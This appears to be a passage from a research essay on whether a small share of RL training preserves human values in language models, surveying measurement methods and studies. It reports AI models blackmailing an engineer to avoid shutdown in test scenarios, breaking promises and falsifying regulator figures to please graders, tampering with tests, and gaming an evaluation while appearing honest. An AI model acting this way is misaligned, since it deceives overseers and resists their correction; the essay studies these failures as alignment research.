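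These cases support the worry that even a small share of RL is enough to produce behaviour that looks like reward-seeking. RL's contribution may instead already be large, but then we can't take reassurance from its being small. The misconduct could also come from human text, since people exaggerate their achievements too. That is a possible explanation for an inflated report, but a less likely one for a habit that happens to raise scores in training.

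### Humanlike and well-behaved are different things

The reply about selecting characters supports only part of what people hope to conclude from the ratio argument. A model that acts like a villain from human fiction is still humanlike, because its behaviour follows patterns that people wrote down, but it isn't well-behaved. At best, the ratio argument supports the conclusion that a model will be humanlike, while most people who find the argument comforting care whether it will be well-behaved.

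Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot suggests that a model can keep its human prior and still behave badly. It declared its love to a journalist and threatened some users. By one outside account, it was trained with pretraining and SFT but no RL. If so, its RL share was zero, and by the ratio argument it should have kept its entire human prior. It may have, since its outbursts resembled those of a jealous and unstable person much more than the behavior of a system pursuing a score. Whether a developer should prefer that kind of failure is debatable, but it is at least easier to recognize, because people have long experience of jealousy.

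Anthropic found a more systematic example in its own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three explanations. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, other training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might not have covered these situations, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

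They now think the gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, while the blackmail scenario involved an agent with tools. Claude apparently treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name. Training the base model on stories about admirable AIs reduced the misconduct, which also suggests that pretraining was the source.

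On this account, the tendencies the model learned from human text were intact and caused the problem. More of the right post-training, including RL, would have made the model less like its pretraining text and better behaved. People who hope that a small share of RL will preserve human values are assuming that human text mostly contains the values one would want in a machine about to be switched off. But much of what people have written about that situation is fiction about machines that fight back.

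### How far alignment training carries over

If a small amount of training can do so much harm, a small amount of good training might repair it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design remedies for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip. By comparison, Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours on similar chips to pretrain each model. The best remedies significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

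Such success isn't automatic. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenarios much like the blackmail test. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on newly generated responses in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

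A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas, did as well as the larger set, which had 85 million tokens and closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broad audit of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing the advice was having an AI rewrite each answer to agree more closely with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, training on the same kind of conversation gave a misalignment rate of 19% instead of about 1%.

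These gains also lasted through RL. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with RL aimed at harmlessness. The versions first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage, and RL improved them further. But in OpenAI's experiment, the advantage from good documents mostly disappeared. The two experiments used different documents, and OpenAI's RL rewarded only reasoning tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that reward cheating.

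Lindsey was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, *Teaching Claude Why* found that training directly on scenarios like the blackmail test lowered the misalignment rate on that test but didn't reduce misconduct in broader audits. This makes emergent misalignment look stranger, because training on one narrow kind of bad code can affect a model almost everywhere, while thousands of examples of good conduct may affect only situations like the ones they depict.

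Earlier training partly determines which of these happens. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. The size of the later stage could not have predicted this difference, because it was the same for each model.

### What the dose can predict

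The ratio argument works only if RL's share of training determines how much of the human prior survives, and if less survives as that share rises. The evidence doesn't fit either condition well. Inoculation prompting and the rewritten advice show that nearly equal amounts of training can leave very different dispositions, so RL's share alone doesn't determine the result. If each insecure example shifts the odds by a constant factor, the relationship is also far from linear, with almost no change at first and then rapid change. Good behaviour, which people who take hope from the argument want to preserve, also sometimes improves with more RL.

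The amount of training still matters when the starting model, the kind of training and the disposition being measured stay the same. Researchers can then plot behaviour against the amount of training and get a meaningful curve. The film-review experiments produced such curves, with a steep fall followed by a plateau. But a curve for training on insecure code wouldn't predict the effect of RL with mathematics problems, and a curve for honesty might not resemble one for kindness.

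RL probably changes a model's knowledge less than its behavior. It usually moves a model's output probabilities only a little, and removing the concept of a promise from a network trained on millions of documents that use it would take an enormous number of rollouts. So a small RL share is reasonable evidence that a model still has the concepts it learned from people. But those concepts include fraud as well as honesty, and an update described by only 13 numbers can greatly change how a model performs. RL can therefore change whether a model tells the truth about its own mistakes while leaving its knowledge of human values almost unchanged.

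## Measuring what is retained instead of what was spent

Researchers can directly measure how much of a model's human character remains after RL. They test the base model for some humanlike behaviour, give the same test to the RL-trained model, and compare the scores.

Let h(θ) be the test score of a model with weights θ, and let θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ again be the weights of the random network, the base model and the finished model. The fraction retained is

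ρ = (h(θ₂) − h(θ₀)) / (h(θ₁) − h(θ₀)).

Suppose a model that has failed at a task can either admit the failure or cover it up. A random network favours admitting it 50% of the time, the base model 90% and the finished model 70%. The base model is 40 percentage points above the random network and the finished model is 20 points above it, so ρ is 20/40, or 50%. RL has removed half of the preference for honesty that the base model learned from human text. This result doesn't depend on how long the RL took.

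This ratio meets the four conditions for a meaningful ratio better than RL's share of training does. Both terms measure the same attribute, provided the test works equally well on both models. The random network's score serves as the zero, and the changes in score from successive stages add up to the total change. Multiplying every score by 100 or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change ρ, but other changes of scale do. In log-odds, the three scores in the example are 0, 2.20 and 0.85, which makes ρ 39% instead of 50%. Researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results. Whether the ratio tracks what survives depends entirely on the test. KL divergence from the base model also compares the model before and after RL, but it counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to human character.

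The formula also assumes that any humanlike behaviour in the finished model is left over from the base model. Experiments with games show that this can be wrong.

### Go: matching people without learning from them

Games make good tests because records of human play show which move a person made in each position. Researchers can count how often a network's top choice matches that move.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the same order as a language model. A network first learned to predict expert players' moves, and RL then improved it. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned by RL alone, starting from random weights and playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares it with a network of the same design trained to predict moves in amateur games. The imitation network matched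 54.3% of moves in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero matched 49.0% after three days of RL, and a larger version matched 51.3% after 40 days.

A player choosing at random would match less than 1% of the moves. If we treat the imitation network as "before" and AlphaGo Zero as "after", ρ is about 90% for the smaller version and 94% for the larger one. But AlphaGo Zero can't have retained anything from human games, because it never saw any. Professionals play many moves because they are good, and RL found those moves independently.

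AlphaGo Zero learned in a less human way than these scores suggest. It discovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn. It also overtook the imitation-trained player within a day.

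For Go, a better zero point would be the score of a network trained by RL alone. Human influence could then show up only in the roughly five points by which imitation beats RL from scratch. Silver and colleagues don't report a score for AlphaGo's network after its RL stage, so we can't tell how much of that margin it kept. This zero point isn't available for language models, because RL on a randomly initialized language model achieves nothing.

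### Diplomacy: the same kind of RL with and without a penalty

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a player can order a unit to support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal alliances through their moves. Many signaling conventions could work, and people use only some of them.

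*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared several agents that learned through self-play. DORA started from random weights, while DNVI started from networks trained to imitate people and then went through similar RL, which makes DNVI the closest parallel to a language model. Diplodocus learned with a KL penalty like the one in RL on language models, but for departing from a model of human play.

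Bakhtin and colleagues measured how human each agent's play remained by checking how often its most probable order matched the human player's in about 630 games held out of training. DORA and DNVI both moved away from human play as RL went on. Diplodocus-High, the version with the stronger penalties, became a much better player while its predictions of human moves stayed accurate. These accuracies appear only in a plot, so ρ can't be calculated exactly. But the curves show that agents with the same number of RL steps can retain very different amounts of human play, which is direct evidence against predicting retention from the number of steps.

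Three expert players reached a similar verdict from anonymized games. Two chose Diplodocus-High as the most humanlike of four agents, and one chose Diplodocus-Low, which had weaker penalties. One expert described Diplodocus-High as "A boring human, but a human nonetheless."

Human habits were also useful. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, an average player would score about 14%. Diplodocus-High scored 27% and ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA scored 13% and came 32nd. DNVI did not enter, but in separate games against other agents it scored 15%, while Diplodocus-High scored 28%. A version of DNVI restricted to limit its drift from human conventions scored 20% in those games.

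DORA's problem was that it had settled on conventions other players did not share, rather than that it lacked skill in general. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it was superhuman at a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human data lost by a wide margin when all its opponents were copies of DORA, which shared the same conventions. One copy of DORA among human-trained agents was no better than average.

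Go and Diplomacy suggest different expectations for whether human character survives RL. When success requires a particular behaviour, such as a strong move in Go, RL may preserve or even rediscover it. When several conventions would earn the same reward, as in Diplomacy, RL can drift to one that people don't use unless something keeps the model close to human play. Honesty probably involves both cases, because accurate notes help a model finish a long task, but an accurate report of failure may earn it no reward.

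Programs can also use such a penalty outside RL. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied one while a program looked ahead for its next move. In chess and Go, the resulting programs predicted human moves better than the imitation networks did, and won more than 85% of games against them. With the imitation network as the starting point, ρ would be above 100%. This can happen because imitation networks often play worse than the people they imitate, so correcting their blunders can make them both stronger and more human-like. Similarly, a base model is an imperfect copy of human behaviour, and further training could in principle bring it closer.

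### A test that suits both models

Language models are harder to compare because a base model continues text and may not answer questions. A low score on a questionnaire could mean only that the model continued the text instead of answering the questions.

Marks and colleagues avoided this problem with a test that requires only the next word. A user tells an assistant that a coin toss will decide its task. Heads means calculating a dice probability, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers made 50 variants by pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids, and swapping heads and tails. The finished model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically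 gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

What the assistant wants doesn't affect how a real coin lands, so the base model's even split is the better prediction of human text. Post-training changed how the model continued the user's words, although it had mainly trained the model to write the assistant's. Marks and colleagues consider one explanation, that the Assistant persona's traits carry over into everything the model writes. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show whether SFT or RL caused the change.

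Counting what is new inside the network gives a very different impression. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate patterns, called features. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. That percentage doesn't measure how much the model's character changed, because the new features often concern matters such as refusing requests or responding to false information, and one of those could affect behaviour more than a thousand features for place names. The researchers also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would miss some of what post-training added.

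### Testing copies from a single RL run

Researchers can isolate the effects of RL by testing copies of a model saved during RL training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with four copies of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

They wanted to know whether the model did what people wanted or what it expected its grader, the program that scores its work, to reward. Normally these coincide, so behaviour can't distinguish them. The researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. They trained another version on documents that stated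 the reverse. If R is how often a version uses double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants double) − logit R(grader wants single),

where logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)), the log-odds. A model whose style doesn't depend on these beliefs has a gap of zero, and a model that sides with the grader has a positive gap.

The average gap in the grader's favour, across three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, grew during RL whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that RL made the model more responsive to graders in particular, and not just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

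Højmark and colleagues then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Belief about the grader | Early in RL | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

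The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a report to a regulator, the late copy's behaviour again depended much more on what it believed about the grader.

A simple before-and-after test could have missed this. Testing only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have shown promise-breaking falling from 24% to 9%, and RL would have seemed to make the model more honest. A good measure of retention therefore has to vary the circumstances, because a disposition includes what a model would do if its beliefs or incentives were different.

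These results don't give a value of ρ, because the earliest copy had already been through some RL and the researchers did not test the base model. They also come from one run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A model that tries to satisfy its grader isn't necessarily less human either, since plenty of employees work towards their targets at the expense of their customers. The tests come closer to measuring whether people can trust the model when what its grader rewards differs from what its users want.

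The same method was also used to compare two models directly before and after RL. Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. In one set of short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's independent impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. However, documents about OpenAI's grader may have been less relevant to a Chinese company's model, so the choice of test could explain part of the difference between the two rises.

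Models can also recognize such a test and adjust to it. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer would count as evidence against reward-seeking, even though its reasoning was clearly reward-seeking.

### Following opinions through later training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions models expressed at many points during post-training. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and had to add the cue "Response:" to get them to answer.

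SFT changed opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, became 15 points more likely to be supportive and only 1 point more likely to be neutral.

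The researchers next trained the models on preferences between answers, using one dataset of human preferences and one of an AI's preferences. They applied DPO, a related method called SIMPO, and PPO, an RL algorithm that scores the model's own rollouts. They conclude that this stage rarely changes the values set by SFT. With the AI's preferences, PPO made answers on abortion 5 points more supportive, which fits that conclusion. But answers on climate change shifted substantially, becoming 20 points more supportive with PPO and 27 points more supportive with SIMPO.

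We can express these figures as the share of the original distribution of opinions that stayed in place. That share was about 95% for PPO on abortion and 73% for SIMPO on climate change. Even these shares overstate how stable the individual answers were, because two questions could swap positions without changing the average.

The preferred and rejected answers in the training data usually expressed similar opinions, so training on them did little to change the model's opinions. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a set of 9,453 prompts whose paired answers took opposite sides. When the preferred answers were the supportive ones, DPO made a model 53 points more supportive on immigration and SIMPO made it 15 points more supportive. PPO still had almost no effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and PPO changed opinions more when they weakened it.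 As in Diplomacy, how much the model changed depended on how strongly the training limited change.

Neither answer on immigration is more human than the other, so the study shows which people a model's opinions resemble but can't show whether the model has become less like people in general.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides related evidence from much larger models. When the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were given only SFT, they scored remarkably similarly on safety tests to the released models, which had also been through RL. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models, and the result seems to conflict with the findings on o3. But both could be right even for a single model, because RL might leave the average score on a safety test unchanged while making good behaviour depend more on what the model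 thinks the grader wants.

### Crossing base models with later training

A before-and-after score sometimes fails because the base model shows almost none of the trait. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment that people also make. In the test of anchoring, for example, a model decides what percentage of a budget to allocate, with or without first being asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

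On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, Google's T5 scored −0.03 as a base model and 0.50 after fine-tuning. The open model OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. With zero as the baseline, ρ would be about −17 for T5 and −8 for OLMo. These numbers are meaningless because each is a substantial score divided by one close to zero.

Itzhak and colleagues instead fine-tuned each base model separately on its own instruction data and on the other model's. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. They conclude that most of these biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings them out.

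The crossed design was useful because tests of the base models alone would have suggested that the biases began with fine-tuning. However, the experiment used SFT instead of RL, and T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text.

A crossed design could also solve the problem that AlphaGo Zero exposed. Take two base models, A and B, that differ in some trait because of their pretraining, and give both the same RL. The fraction of the difference that survives is

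ρ_d = (h(A₂) − h(B₂)) / (h(A₁) − h(B₁)),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after RL. If RL would teach a habit to any model, that habit tends to raise both final scores and cancel out. What remains must come from the base models.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues with documents about well-behaved AI, the two models' rates of misaligned choices differed by 36 percentage points before post-training and by 25 points afterwards, so about 69% of the difference remained. This figure is approximate because the later test added a prompt asking for good behaviour, and the post-training consisted of SFT and DPO.

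Crossed designs can also show how much of the variation between models comes from each stage, but only for the range of training that the researchers tried. Suppose two base models admit their mistakes 80% and 50% of the time after one kind of RL, and 70% and 40% after another. Switching base models changes the rate by 30 points, and switching the kind of RL changes it by 10. The base model therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, since 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.9. If the researchers replace the second kind of RL with one that rewards concealment, its rates might be 35% and 5%. Switching the kind of RL now changes the rate by 45 points, and the base model's share falls to 31%, although the base models are the same.

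### One trait at a time

None of these tests covers a model's values as a whole. A company could measure politeness, candour and many other traits, but to combine them into one figure it would have to decide how much weight to give each. If a model retains 95% of its politeness and 40% of its candour, the average is 68% with equal weights, 81% if politeness counts three times as much as candour, and 54% if candour counts three times as much as politeness. The right weights depend on what people care about, so they can't be determined from the model's behaviour.

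Itzhak and colleagues compared whole profiles of the 32 bias scores instead of combining the scores into a single total. A similar profile of dispositions would show which traits survived RL, although it would still depend on which traits the researchers thought to include and which situations they tested. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they used, because a model might reason about graders when it writes code and behave quite differently in ordinary conversation.
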